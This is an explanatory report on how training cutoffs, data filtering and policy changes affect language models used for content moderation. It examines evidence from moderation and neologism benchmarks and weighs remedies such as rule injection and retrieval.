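# Why fixed training data leaves language models behind on changing harmful content, and whether added rules or retrieval close the gap

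## How moderation models get their knowledge and what changes after training

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against its rules and removing, hiding or restricting whatever breaks them. On almost all large social networks, software now does the first check, as Neumann, Turk and colleagues describe in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), while human reviewers mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training data. More and more of that software consists of large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. These models learn most of what they know before a fixed date, but slang, evasion tactics and platform rules keep changing afterward. This raises the question of how far the models fall behind and whether adding written rules or retrieved text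 can close the gap.

Early automated systems checked posts against lists of banned words and digital fingerprints of known files, and users got round them with small alterations. Platforms then trained small classifiers on posts that people had labelled, and the better ones, such as those based on Google's BERT (2018), took account of the words around each word. The latest systems use large language models, which can take the rules as text and apply them without a labelled dataset, as Palla, Redondo García and colleagues point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025).

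### How a model judges a post

The prompt is the text that a model receives at the moment of judgment. At Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, join an instruction, a policy and a piece of content into one prompt, and the model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. The system flags the post if

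Pr(violation | prompt; θ) ≥ τ

where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Engineers set τ on a separate batch of labelled posts, lower if a missed violation is the costlier mistake and higher if a wrongly flagged post is. Meta's sample prompt also gives the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, and tells the model to go through the policies one at a time before it answers.

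A moderation model learns language during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. By predicting the next word throughout a fixed corpus, much of it from the web, the model learns the contexts in which each word usually appears. Some of that corpus may discuss platform rules, but the model processes them as ordinary text, in whatever version was online.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for one task, here posts and reviewers' verdicts on them. It puts a policy into the weights only indirectly, through the verdicts, and good verdicts are slow to collect. At Meta, the policy writers label a few hundred posts and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months. If the guidelines change in the meantime, relabelling the old posts is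 often impractical, as Palla and colleagues note, so a training set can contain verdicts from two versions of the rules.

A platform can change the prompt without changing the model's weights. It mainly uses the prompt to supply its policy, the written rules for what counts as a violation. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, for instance, forbids direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, on the basis of race, disability, religious affiliation, sexual orientation and several other characteristics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes such a policy as input and uses it to label posts, while Meta's older Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories.

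A rule base is more concrete than a policy. It is a list, written by experts, of what each type of violation looks like. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Harmful Content Detection Benchmark*, compiled one while annotating posts from a large Chinese social platform. Whenever a genuine violation matched no existing rule, the annotators added a rule or revised an old one. Rule injection means putting a policy or a rule base into the prompt.

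Retrieval means fetching stored or online text relevant to a post and using it to judge that post. The text can come from the web, a long policy document, or a case library. A case library is an editable store of labeled past posts, which the system searches for posts similar to the new one.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers publish these dates but define them differently. Anthropic gives two for its Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on public information up to July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that another developer's date may cover only pretraining. In that case, later data on users' preferences can add a small amount of newer information.

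In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the cutoff from models' answers to dated questions. They assembled 200 four-option questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, tested models on them without reference material, and looked for the month when accuracy stopped falling and stayed low.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
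| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

A model's knowledge can taper off over several months. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall with facts dated October 2025 and reached its low level only with those dated June 2026. The cutoff also depended on the subject and was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for macroeconomics and policy. The estimate for Haiku 4.5 is the least certain in the table, since resampling the questions gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025. Knowledge of slang probably tapers off even more gradually, because a new word can take months or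 years to spread through the text that models train on, whereas the press reports an interest-rate decision the same day. By this measure, the five models were roughly one to eight months out of date at release, and the gap widens for as long as a platform keeps using the same model.

### Scoring a moderation model

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the system flags. A cautious system can have high precision and poor recall, and a trigger-happy one the reverse, so researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

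F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prevalence is the share of posts in a test set that are violations. Suppose a test set has 10,000 posts and 1,000 of them are violations, a prevalence of 10%. A model correctly flags 800 of the violations and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 harmless posts. Recall is 800/1,000 = 0.80, precision is 800/1,250 = 0.64, and F1 is 0.71. A model that flagged every post would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18. With several classes, such as fraud, gambling and abuse, macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

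Violations tend to be rare on real platforms. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied comments from a large German newspaper whose moderators read every comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of 256,173, or about 6.5%. Violations can make up a much larger share of research test sets. The benchmark from Liu and colleagues has 1,000 posts for each of five types of violation and 1,000 harmless posts, so five in six are violations.

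### What can change after training

The correct label for a post depends on what the post means and on what the rules forbid, and both can move. In symbols,

y(x, t) = g(m(x, t), p(t))

where x is the post, m(x, t) is what it means to its readers at time t, p(t) is the policy in force at that time, and g is the act of applying the policy to the meaning. Researchers differ on which part moves most. For Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, it is the policy: they index labels and policy by time and treat the meaning of content as relatively stable. Liu and colleagues put the weight on the content, arguing that pretraining data stands still while harmful posts evolve.

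New words and new meanings alter m. "Gammon" is a British word for cured ham. Around 2017 and 2018, people online began using it as an insult for an older white man, typically a Brexit supporter, whose face goes as pink as the meat when he is angry. *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* (McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues, 2022) lists it among 21 words that gained an offensive sense, and dates that sense to 2018. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) observes that the word's meaning, topic (from food to politics) and tone all changed at once. A model trained only on older text would take "what a gammon" for a remark about food.

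"Gammon" shows the mechanism but is weak evidence about today's failures, because any current model has had years of the newer usage to learn from. Rarity can matter as well as dates. The word occurs four times in the 226,275 tweets that McGillivray and colleagues sampled from 2019, and a sense that rare may leave little trace in a model even when it appears well before the cutoff. The old sense of a word also persists alongside the new one. "Beta", a software term, is also an insult for a man whom the speaker considers weak, but only eight of the 56 uses they report from 2020 were offensive, so a filter that banned the word would be wrong most of the time.

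Other neologisms are new strings of letters. Di Bonaventura and colleagues distinguish new terms for new things ("long covid"), blends of existing words ("doomscrolling") and old words with new senses ("ice" for a petrol or diesel vehicle). The words in a blend convey some of its meaning. A word like "ice" seems harder because the model already interprets it confidently and wrongly.

Deliberate disguise hides a word's meaning without changing it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Chinese users who want to insult someone's mother may replace the word for "mother" with a similar-sounding word for a musical instrument. Emojis and look-alike characters serve the same purpose. The model can recognize the insult in its usual spelling but fails to connect the odd spelling to the familiar word. Whether it detects a disguise therefore depends only loosely on its training cutoff. It may miss a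 trick that is older than the cutoff, and it may detect a new one from how the disguised word sounds. Disguise also overlaps with new vocabulary, since a disguise that enough people adopt becomes a word in its own right.

A policy change can alter the correct label for a post whose text stays the same. In January 2025, Meta added an exemption to its hateful conduct rules that allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" (Fortune, 2025). A post calling gay people mentally ill therefore became permissible on Facebook. A model trained on decisions made under the old rules would still flag that post, even if it understood current English well.

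Lu and colleagues simulated such a change using 50,000 posts related to antagonism between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Moderators graded each post on a four-step scale from safe to high risk. Experts then wrote four exemptions, including one for factual statements about a particular person that do not generalise to men or women as a group, and one for legal information not tied to a public controversy. The exemptions changed the grades of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the collection. The simulation does not show what the platform did, but it isolates the effect of the policy because the text and images stay the same.

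The share of posts that are violations can also change while meanings and rules stay the same. The model from the worked example flags 80% of violations and 5% of harmless posts. If violations fall from 1,000 to 500 in every 10,000 posts, its precision drops to 0.46 and its F1 to 0.58, even though it classifies each post the same way as before.

Machine-learning researchers have an older term for these changes, concept drift. In the version Justen and colleagues use, "real" drift is a change in p(y|X), the probability of a label given the input, as when moderators start to apply a stricter standard. "Virtual" drift is a change in p(X), the mix of inputs, which includes both the changing language of abuse and a changing share of abusive comments. "Gammon" fits this scheme badly. The same sentence now deserves a different label, so p(y|X) has changed even though no moderator has changed a standard.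 Splitting the label into meaning and policy separates these two causes, which need different fixes.

### Which remedy could reach which change

Training a newer model on newer text should help it recognize vocabulary up to the new cutoff and disguises common enough to appear in that text. It does little to help the model apply a changed policy. A model pretrained last month but fine-tuned on verdicts that predate a policy exemption will reproduce the old verdicts, unless someone relabels the examples or the prompt overrides them.

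Rule injection suits a changed policy best, because an exemption can be written as a sentence and added directly to the prompt. It can also cover a new word, once someone has noticed the word and written an entry for it. For disguised words, a general warning about sound-alikes may be enough, because the model has already learned the underlying meaning, while a list of every variant would never be finished. However, the model may not follow the added text faithfully. Palla and colleagues cite evidence that replacing paragraphs with bullet points can change a model's output. Neumann and colleagues point out that a platform's instructions rank below those of the model's developer, so what looks like a hard rule is one instruction among several.

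A case library could in principle help a system handle new words, new disguises and changed rules. If the library contains a labelled example of a new insult, the system can copy the label without needing a definition. When policy changes, moderators can relabel the stored cases, but they have to find all the affected ones first. A disguise that nobody has labelled yet will also have no close match in the library. Web search needs no labelling and can find the meaning of a word that is a few weeks old, if someone has explained it online. It is less promising for a brand-new disguise, and it can find a platform's public rules but not the internal guidelines its reviewers use.

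When the share of violating posts changes, the platform can reset the threshold τ on a recent sample of posts, since none of these tools is right for that change. A researcher checking whether the model itself has got worse can hold that share constant across the periods being compared.

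## The argument that fixed training data leaves models behind

Liu and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences of the paper that introduced ChineseHarm-Bench, their benchmark of Chinese posts. It can be written as the following premises.

1. Pretraining data stops changing once training ends.
2. Developers usually clean that data, so it may contain too little harmful text to learn from.
3. Harmful content keeps changing, partly because the people who post it are trying to evade detection.
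4. A model cannot make up for gaps in its training data by reasoning from the post alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that someone has to supply the missing knowledge from outside, for instance as a rule base. This conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which they leave unstated. If a model could work out an unfamiliar insult from the rest of the sentence, old data would do little harm. They also hedge the premise about cleaning and cite nothing for it.

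The list contains two arguments. The first is that the training data is old and the world has changed since it was collected. The second is that filtering removes harmful examples from the data, which would be a problem even if harmful content never changed. A model trained today on heavily filtered text could miss insults that are decades old, while a model trained in 2019 on unfiltered text would recognize those insults but miss newer ones. Newer text fixes the first problem, and filtering less or adding harmful examples back in fixes the second.

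A rule base can help with both gaps. This is useful in practice, but when added rules raise a model's score, as they mostly did on ChineseHarm-Bench, the gain doesn't show which gap they filled.

Rule bases also go out of date. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs, which annotators wrote from violation records of recent years, cannot cover everything that happens on a real platform. The system they recommend also stores the rules partly in a model's weights, because a smaller model is trained on synthetic violations that a large model writes from the rules and a list of evasion tactics. Covering a tactic that appears later requires a new rule in the prompt or another round of training.

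### Age and filtering as separate causes

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for distinguishing the two. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying one property of the data at a time.

To study how the age of training data affects performance, researchers trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on dated examples from five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining data and the test. They fell even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same period as the test, and they fell faster when the test was newer than the pretraining data than when it was older.

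That effect is small. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test data reduced performance by far more, about 2.8 points. For a platform that fine-tunes its own model, outdated verdicts in the fine-tuning data may therefore matter more than outdated pretraining data. But none of the five tasks was about harmful content, and most words in a news article mean what they meant three years ago. A model could lose only 0.4 points on average and still fail on all of the few posts whose meaning depends on a new word.

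Longpre and colleagues scored training documents with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, and removed those above a chosen score. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognizing toxic language, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples of it. The opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, produced the best recognition on every test.

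The premise about cleaning holds for toxicity filters but not for every kind of curation. Filters that removed low-quality text improved toxicity recognition by about 2%, even though they discarded a lot of data.

The two causes can also have opposite effects. Longpre and colleagues found that more recent web text was slightly less toxic than older text, so a model trained on a newer corpus may learn more current vocabulary but less about abuse. The models they tested were small by today's standards. The effect of data age was clear at 1.5 billion parameters and nearly absent at 20 million, which suggests that it doesn't simply disappear as models grow, but two sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

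### The paper cited for the limits of static data

Liu and colleagues cite *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) for the claim that static data limits a model's ability to adapt. That paper studies what instruction tuning adds to a model, not the effect of static data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as requests, so that the model answers a request instead of continuing the text. A base model, which has had only pretraining, can often do a task too if the prompt contains a few solved examples. Researchers call this in-context learning.

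Bigoulaeva and her co-authors instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 and Mistral, and compared them with the corresponding base models. The main comparison used 21 tasks, including translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The tuned models received no examples, while the base models received a few. Scores for the two groups were significantly correlated across tasks. These are three of the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2:

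| Task | Chance | Base model with examples | Tuned model without examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about social situations | 33 | 64 | 61 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33 | 37 | 81 |

Instruction tuning made a large difference to the last task, which was part of the tuning data. The tuned model did no better than the base model on the other two tasks, which were not in that data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what tuned models can do, much as it limits base models. The correlation alone doesn't establish this. They rely on earlier research for the link between base models and pretraining data, because the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral have not published their pretraining data.

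These results don't support a claim about change over time. The experiments vary neither the date of the training text nor the date of the tests, and each comparison is between models that share a pretraining corpus. At most, the paper supports the narrower idea that a fine-tuned model is still limited by its pretraining, and its evidence for that concerns kinds of task rather than vocabulary. The models are also small ones from 2023, so their failures don't show what current systems can't do.

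One side experiment is more relevant to the argument about filtering. When the researchers translated the prompt for the social questions into Scottish Gaelic, both the tuned model and the base model with examples fell to about 34, roughly chance. Gaelic is an old language, but there is little of it online. The result suggests that models struggle with language that is rare in their training data, whatever its age.

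The paper also offers some support for the other side. It states explicitly that models extrapolate from their training data as well as recall it, so a model might be able to interpret a word it has never seen. The base models' success with a few examples also favours supplying knowledge through the prompt. The paper is therefore weak support for the argument, but the claim about age doesn't depend on it, because Longpre and colleagues tested that claim directly.

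### An earlier version: "concept lag"

A year before ChineseHarm-Bench, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues at Google (2024) called this problem "concept lag" in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*. They explained that training a large model takes so much computing power that the model may lack information about recent events, such as a violent attack or a new scam. They did not mention filtering.

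As a remedy, they suggested putting labelled examples of the emerging threat into the prompt. They had already tried a version of this on 50,000 English comments, using Google's PaLM 2. For each comment, the system found the three most similar violations and the two most similar harmless comments among those human reviewers had already judged. Using these instead of fixed, hand-picked examples raised the larger PaLM 2 model's accuracy on harassment from 86.2% to 90.1%, but lowered its accuracy on election misinformation from 98.7% to 98.2%.

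This shows that similar examples can help, but it does not test concept lag. The comments and the examples came from the same period, and the search excluded only the comment under review, so it could return examples posted after that comment. A test of concept lag would use a threat that arose after PaLM 2's training and only the examples available at the time.

Thomas and colleagues also examined disagreements between the model and human reviewers. The model flagged a comment containing "88", a Nazi code that the human reviewer had apparently missed. But it missed "80 million dead people", shorthand for the false claim that more people voted in 2020 than was possible. PaLM 2 came out in 2023, so the age of its data probably doesn't explain why it missed a phrase about the 2020 election. Moderation models can miss coded language for other reasons, so an error on an obscure phrase does not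 by itself show that a model's training data is out of date.

They treated policy changes separately. They argued that policy staff could rewrite the instructions in the prompt and the model would enforce the new version immediately. Their experiments on the 50,000 comments kept the policy wording fixed, so they did not test this either.

### Three replies

The most direct reply is that the fourth premise is false, because models can often infer what a new word means from the way a post uses it. How well they do this is an empirical question, but short posts give them little context. Half of the comments in Google's sample had 11 words or fewer. When Thomas and colleagues checked 100 of the hate speech comments without the surrounding conversation, they could not judge 8% of them. A moderation system that receives only the comment has the same difficulty. Inference should also work less well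 for old words with new meanings, such as "gammon".

A second reply is that developers keep releasing models with later cutoffs. This is a good answer to any claim that models fall permanently behind. The recent models in the table of cutoffs were only one to eight months out of date at release, so a platform that always used the newest one would be months rather than years behind.

Platforms don't always use the newest model. Longpre and colleagues estimate that in April 2023, models pretrained before 2020 still made up 58% of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Thomas and colleagues warn that a prompt tuned for one version of a model may work less well with the next, so a platform needs a set of labelled posts to check each replacement. A later cutoff also doesn't address the filtering of training data.

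The third reply, which seems right, is that a change of policy is not a gap in knowledge. Two platforms can judge the same post differently on the same day, and a model cannot match both, whatever its training date, unless someone specifies whose rules to apply.

Even when a model is given the rules, it may not apply them. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four invented sets of rules, each of which permitted everything it did not forbid. For example, the rules for shopping reviews banned insults in general, while those for e-sports chat banned insults only if they were about gender. Six models examined in more detail had an average F1 of 0.58. GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.72 under the shopping rules to 0.51 under the e-sports rules. *GMP* attributes this drop to the model reacting to offensive-sounding words instead of following the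 rule.

Differences in prevalence probably explain part of that fall. General insults were the most common type of violation in the collection, so violations must have been much more prevalent under the shopping rules than under the e-sports rules, and that alone would make precision higher under the shopping rules. The labels are also imperfect, since three language models supplied most of them and human experts intervened only when all three disagreed.

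Dong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is applying the rules rather than missing knowledge, partly because web search raised one model's average F1 on this task only from 0.53 to 0.55. But they built the collection largely from existing public datasets and did not select texts for new slang, so search had few knowledge gaps to fill. The experiment is good evidence that models can know the language and still misapply a rule, but it provides little evidence about how they perform when they don't know the language.

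### Four predictions

If old training data is a cause of moderation errors, four things should follow. The table compares them with what we would expect if the cause were filtering or a change of policy.

| Prediction if the data is too old | If the data is too heavily filtered | If the policy has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Knowledge of words falls around the cutoff | The model is weak on harmful words of any date | Errors are unrelated to the date of the words |
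| 2. Later models do better on the same words | Later models improve only if their data contains more harmful text | Later models show no reliable improvement |
| 3. Supplying the missing meaning restores accuracy | Supplying meanings helps with old words too | Only the new rule helps, if the model follows it |
| 4. Adding cases of new words to an outside store works without retraining | Adding cases of old words works too | Relabelling the affected cases works |

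A drop in performance around the training cutoff is the easiest prediction to check, but also the easiest to misread, because the newest words tend to be the rarest and a model might do worse on them wherever its cutoff lay. The drop is evidence that outdated training data is the cause only if it comes later in models with later cutoffs.

That requires comparing an older and a newer model on the same words. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so the comparison needs a correction. Let A be accuracy, "between" the words that arose between the two cutoffs, and "before" the words older than both:

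D = [A_new(between) − A_old(between)] − [A_new(before) − A_old(before)]

Suppose the older model scores 90% on the old words and 50% on those from between the cutoffs, and the newer one scores 94% and 85%. The newer model gains 35 points on the more recent words but also 4 points on words both models could have learned, so D is 31 points. A value near zero would suggest that the newer model is better in general, or that the older one can already infer what it wasn't trained on. Commercial models differ in size and training method as well as in date, so even a corrected comparison isolates the effect of date less well than one between Longpre and colleagues' four models.

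Supplying the missing fact tests more directly whether missing knowledge causes the errors, because the model stays the same. If it does, adding a definition of the new word to the prompt should raise accuracy on posts that use it to about the level the model reaches on older words. A smaller rise would not be enough evidence, since extra material in a prompt can help even when the model lacks no facts. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, two worked examples raised average F1 under the invented rules by 0.03. The control is to define familiar words as well and check whether accuracy on them rises less. If the definition of the new word makes no difference, the model either knew the word already or is failing for some other reason, such as not following the policy.

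The prediction about outside stores is partly an engineering claim, which researchers could test by freezing every model in the system, editing the stored cases, and checking that verdicts change on the affected posts and no others. Lu and colleagues designed CaseLaw to work this way, without retraining or rewriting prompts.

Such a system still contains trained parts that can become outdated. CaseLaw uses NoteCap, a model trained on 100,000 annotated posts, to help describe each new post in a structured form before searching for similar cases. If NoteCap describes a post incorrectly because of a new word, the search may return the wrong cases even if the library is up to date. A thorough test would therefore change the labels on familiar posts and also add cases with words that appeared after NoteCap was trained.

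## Tests of new words against training cutoffs

Testing whether a model's knowledge of words declines around its training cutoff requires words that can be reliably dated. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, for new words in English, Korean and Chinese. These benchmarks test vocabulary, not the ability to judge a post against a policy, so they can reveal a gap in knowledge but not how many moderation errors it causes.

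The first two benchmarks, both in English, were *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) and *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024). *NEO-BENCH* contains 2,505 neologisms, mostly from 2020 to 2023. Models struggled to predict text containing them and especially to translate it. Other researchers have since used these words to build hate speech tests. *NewTerm* contains 300 terms a year from those that three online dictionaries added in 2022 and 2023, such as "tall relative", meaning an influential patron. Accuracy was over 20% lower when a model did not understand the term in the question. Models with later cutoffs had learned only some of the terms.

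Neither benchmark separates the effect of the cutoff from other difficulties. A dictionary may add a word years after people start using it, so the date of the entry is weak evidence of whether a model could have seen the word in training. Deng and colleagues also picked the terms whose meanings were hardest for GPT-4 to guess from the spelling, so their result measures performance on difficult terms. A fixed list also gets easier as newer models train on text that contains it, as *NEO-BENCH* acknowledges.

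### How KoAGE dates words and tests models

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) dates 4,271 Korean neologisms by year of first recorded use and scores 21 models separately on words from before and after each model's training cutoff.

About 69% of the words come from published surveys and studies of Korean neologisms. For the rest, the researchers searched 12.8 million documents, including newspapers, chat messages, video comments and transcribed speech, along with web search results and popular YouTube videos. They searched for common word-building patterns, phrases such as "the neologism X", and strings missing from dictionaries. This produced 3.9 million candidates, most of them junk. They ranked the candidates with a classifier and removed established words using a list of 1.7 million known forms. They then used a language model to assess, from dated examples of each top-ranked candidate,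 whether the expression was new around the year it first appeared. They used a model from another company to recheck the doubtful verdicts and a sample of the confident ones. A human annotator checked 200 accepted items and confirmed that 95.5% were neologisms.

Each word's date is the year of the earliest use the researchers could find in the right sense, either in a dated source or among the first 200 search results. This date fell within a year of the lexicographers' date for 90% of the words the researchers could check. The remaining errors mostly date words too late, because a word can be older than its earliest recorded use but not younger. Some words counted as post-cutoff were therefore probably in the training data, which raises post-cutoff scores and makes the gap with pre-cutoff scores look smaller than it is.

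The four comprehension tasks use words from 2020 onward:

- Define the word with no context (2,504 words). The prompt tells the model to write "don't know" instead of guessing.
- Define the word after reading one sentence that uses it (1,819 words).
- Fill a blank in a sentence from four options (1,230 questions). The wrong options are another neologism formed in the same way, an expression rejected during collection, and a near-synonym that doesn't fit.
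- Identify how the word was formed (1,332 words), with or without its definition. For example, *gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, takes one syllable from each of three words.

A language model graded the definitions, and it came from a different company than the model being tested. Only fully correct definitions counted, and the grader agreed with a human rater 89% of the time on whether a definition was fully correct. The results below are the percentages correct for words from before and after the training cutoff. Open-weight models are models anyone can download.

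| | Word alone | With one example | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 proprietary models, mean | 34.7 / 11.1 | 51.7 / 31.2 | 91.1 / 83.3 |
| 8 open-weight models, mean | 11.1 / 1.1 | 31.4 / 15.3 | 76.5 / 59.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cutoff February 2026) | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (cutoff January 2026) | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 92.8 / 86.4 |

The post-cutoff figures for the newest models are based on few words. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to define 82 words without context, and its perfect multiple-choice score comes from 22 questions. The overall gap is better supported. When Kim and colleagues counted only words that appeared at least a year after a model's cutoff, the average for proprietary models was 10.1%, close to the original 11.1%.

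Even that 11.1% probably overstates what models remember, because they seem to have worked out some words from their parts. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the post-cutoff words whose parts make the meaning fairly clear, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones. The lower figure is more relevant to coded insults, which are often opaque on purpose.

### Whether the drop follows the cutoff

The drop points to the cutoff only if it comes later in models with later cutoffs. Kim and colleagues give scores by year for several models, and these are the percentages of web-collected words that five of them could define without context:

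| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 37 | 15 | 7 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 65 | 58 | 46 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 75 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 62 | 35 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 58 | 42 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 69 | 64 | 56 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 26 |
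| Number of words | | 100 | 59 | 68 | 72 | 98 | 183 | 153 |

Gemini 3 Flash shows the clearest drop at its training cutoff, from 62% on words from 2024 to 35% on words from 2025. Between 2025 and 2026, the two models with cutoffs in early 2026 lost 10 and 16 points, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o, whose training data covers neither year, stayed level. If the 2026 words were simply harder, GPT-5's score should have dropped too. However, Gemini 3 Flash lost another nine points on the 2026 words, which its stated cutoff doesn't explain.

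The corrected comparison D, which subtracts a newer model's general advantage, works best with two models of similar strength. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol come close. Gemini defined 71% of the words from 2020 to 2024, against 61% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For words from 2025, nearly all of them too late for Gemini's training data, the order reverses:

D = (42 − 35) − (61 − 71) = 17 points

With 183 words from 2025, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the two models come from different companies and differ in more than their cutoff dates. With GPT-4o as the older model, the same calculation gives a difference of only about 1 point. GPT-4o scored just 22% on words from 2020 to 2022, so its score had little room to fall on later words. The measure can therefore miss a cutoff effect when the older model does poorly on words from every period.

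Kim and colleagues also found that the five models in their analysis by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff years. The researchers call this range a striking regularity that holds whatever a model's overall ability. In their fuller results, none of the 12 models with a published cutoff defined more than 30%. The lower end of the range doesn't hold, because Solar Pro 4, a 2026 model from the Korean company Upstage, defined only 1.1%.

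### Rare words before the cutoff

The proprietary models also failed to define about 65% of the words that appeared before their cutoffs, so the cutoffs alone can't explain the failures. GPT-5's scores fall steadily from 65% for words from 2020 to 35% for words from 2023, even though all of those words predate its cutoff.

A new word takes time to accumulate in the text that models train on. In the Korean documents, the median word up to one year old at a model's cutoff appeared in 6 documents, and the median word at least five years old appeared in 14. Among five models from 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose with the number of mentions and, after controlling for mentions, by 3.5 points for each year of the word's age. The document counts come from the researchers' own collection, so they are only a rough guide to what each model saw in training.

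Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *KoNeoBench*, which tested nine models on 1,785 Korean newspaper neologisms that lexicographers had collected between 2020 and 2024. GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 7.49 out of ten for its definitions when given only the word and 8.69 when also given an example of the word in use. Scores were lower for more recent words, but the drop was smaller when models had an example. Most of the models came out after most of the words, so Lee and colleagues argue that the cutoff can't be the only cause and that the words' low frequency also matters.

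This is useful support but not independent confirmation, because both Korean benchmarks draw on the same annual survey of newspaper neologisms. *KoNeoBench* also doesn't separate results by each model's cutoff, and its scores can't be compared with the percentages in *KoAGE* because its ten-point scale gives credit for fluency and partly correct definitions.

Because rare words are harder for models, replacing a moderation model with a newer one helps only after a delay. If a model's training data runs up to last month, it may contain last month's insult only a handful of times, if at all. The model should do much better on slang that has been around for several years. The slang most typical of social media also seems to be the hardest. In *KoAGE*, models defined 37% of institutional terms, such as names for policies and social groups, but 27% of colloquial words. Half of the colloquial words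 were blends and abbreviations, which leave out parts of the words they come from.

### What models can infer from context

The Korean results show that a model can sometimes work out a missing meaning from context, so the premise that it can't do this from a post is too strong. One example sentence raised the proprietary models' accuracy on post-cutoff words from 11.1% to 31.2%. With the sentence, accuracy was 25.8% on post-cutoff words that a model had at first failed to define. In multiple choice, these models chose the right word 83.3% of the time for post-cutoff words, compared with 25% for guessing.

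Multiple choice is the weaker evidence, because a model can succeed by eliminating options that don't fit. But requiring a correct definition may set too high a standard for moderation, where it can be enough to recognize that a word insults a certain group. On the items shared by the two tasks, before and after the cutoff combined, the proprietary models gave fully correct definitions for 50.3% and at least partly correct ones for 80.6%. However, a partly correct definition can get the target of a word wrong, and whether a post breaks a hate speech rule may depend on the target.

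The example sentences were also more helpful than many real posts would be. They came from reference books, news articles and other dated documents, and the researchers checked that each used the word in the intended sense. Real comments are often very short, and people trying to evade detection have no reason to make a code word's meaning clear. These results are best read as showing what models can infer from good context. Web search narrowed the gap further but did not close it for the three models that Kim and colleagues tested with search.

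### Whether a definition corrects an earlier belief

The task about how words were formed indirectly tests whether a definition in the prompt makes up for missing knowledge. Adding the correct definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 points on post-cutoff words but only 3.3 points on older ones. With definitions, the models did slightly better on post-cutoff words (59.3%) than on older ones (57.2%).

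Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct, but a simpler explanation for much of the difference is whether the model already knew the definition. Among the older words, a definition added 5.3 points when the model had been unable to define the word, and 0.2 points when it had already defined it correctly. In the second case, the definition gave the model no new information. It also didn't contradict the model's mistaken analysis, because the researchers had reworded the definitions to remove hints about how the words were formed.

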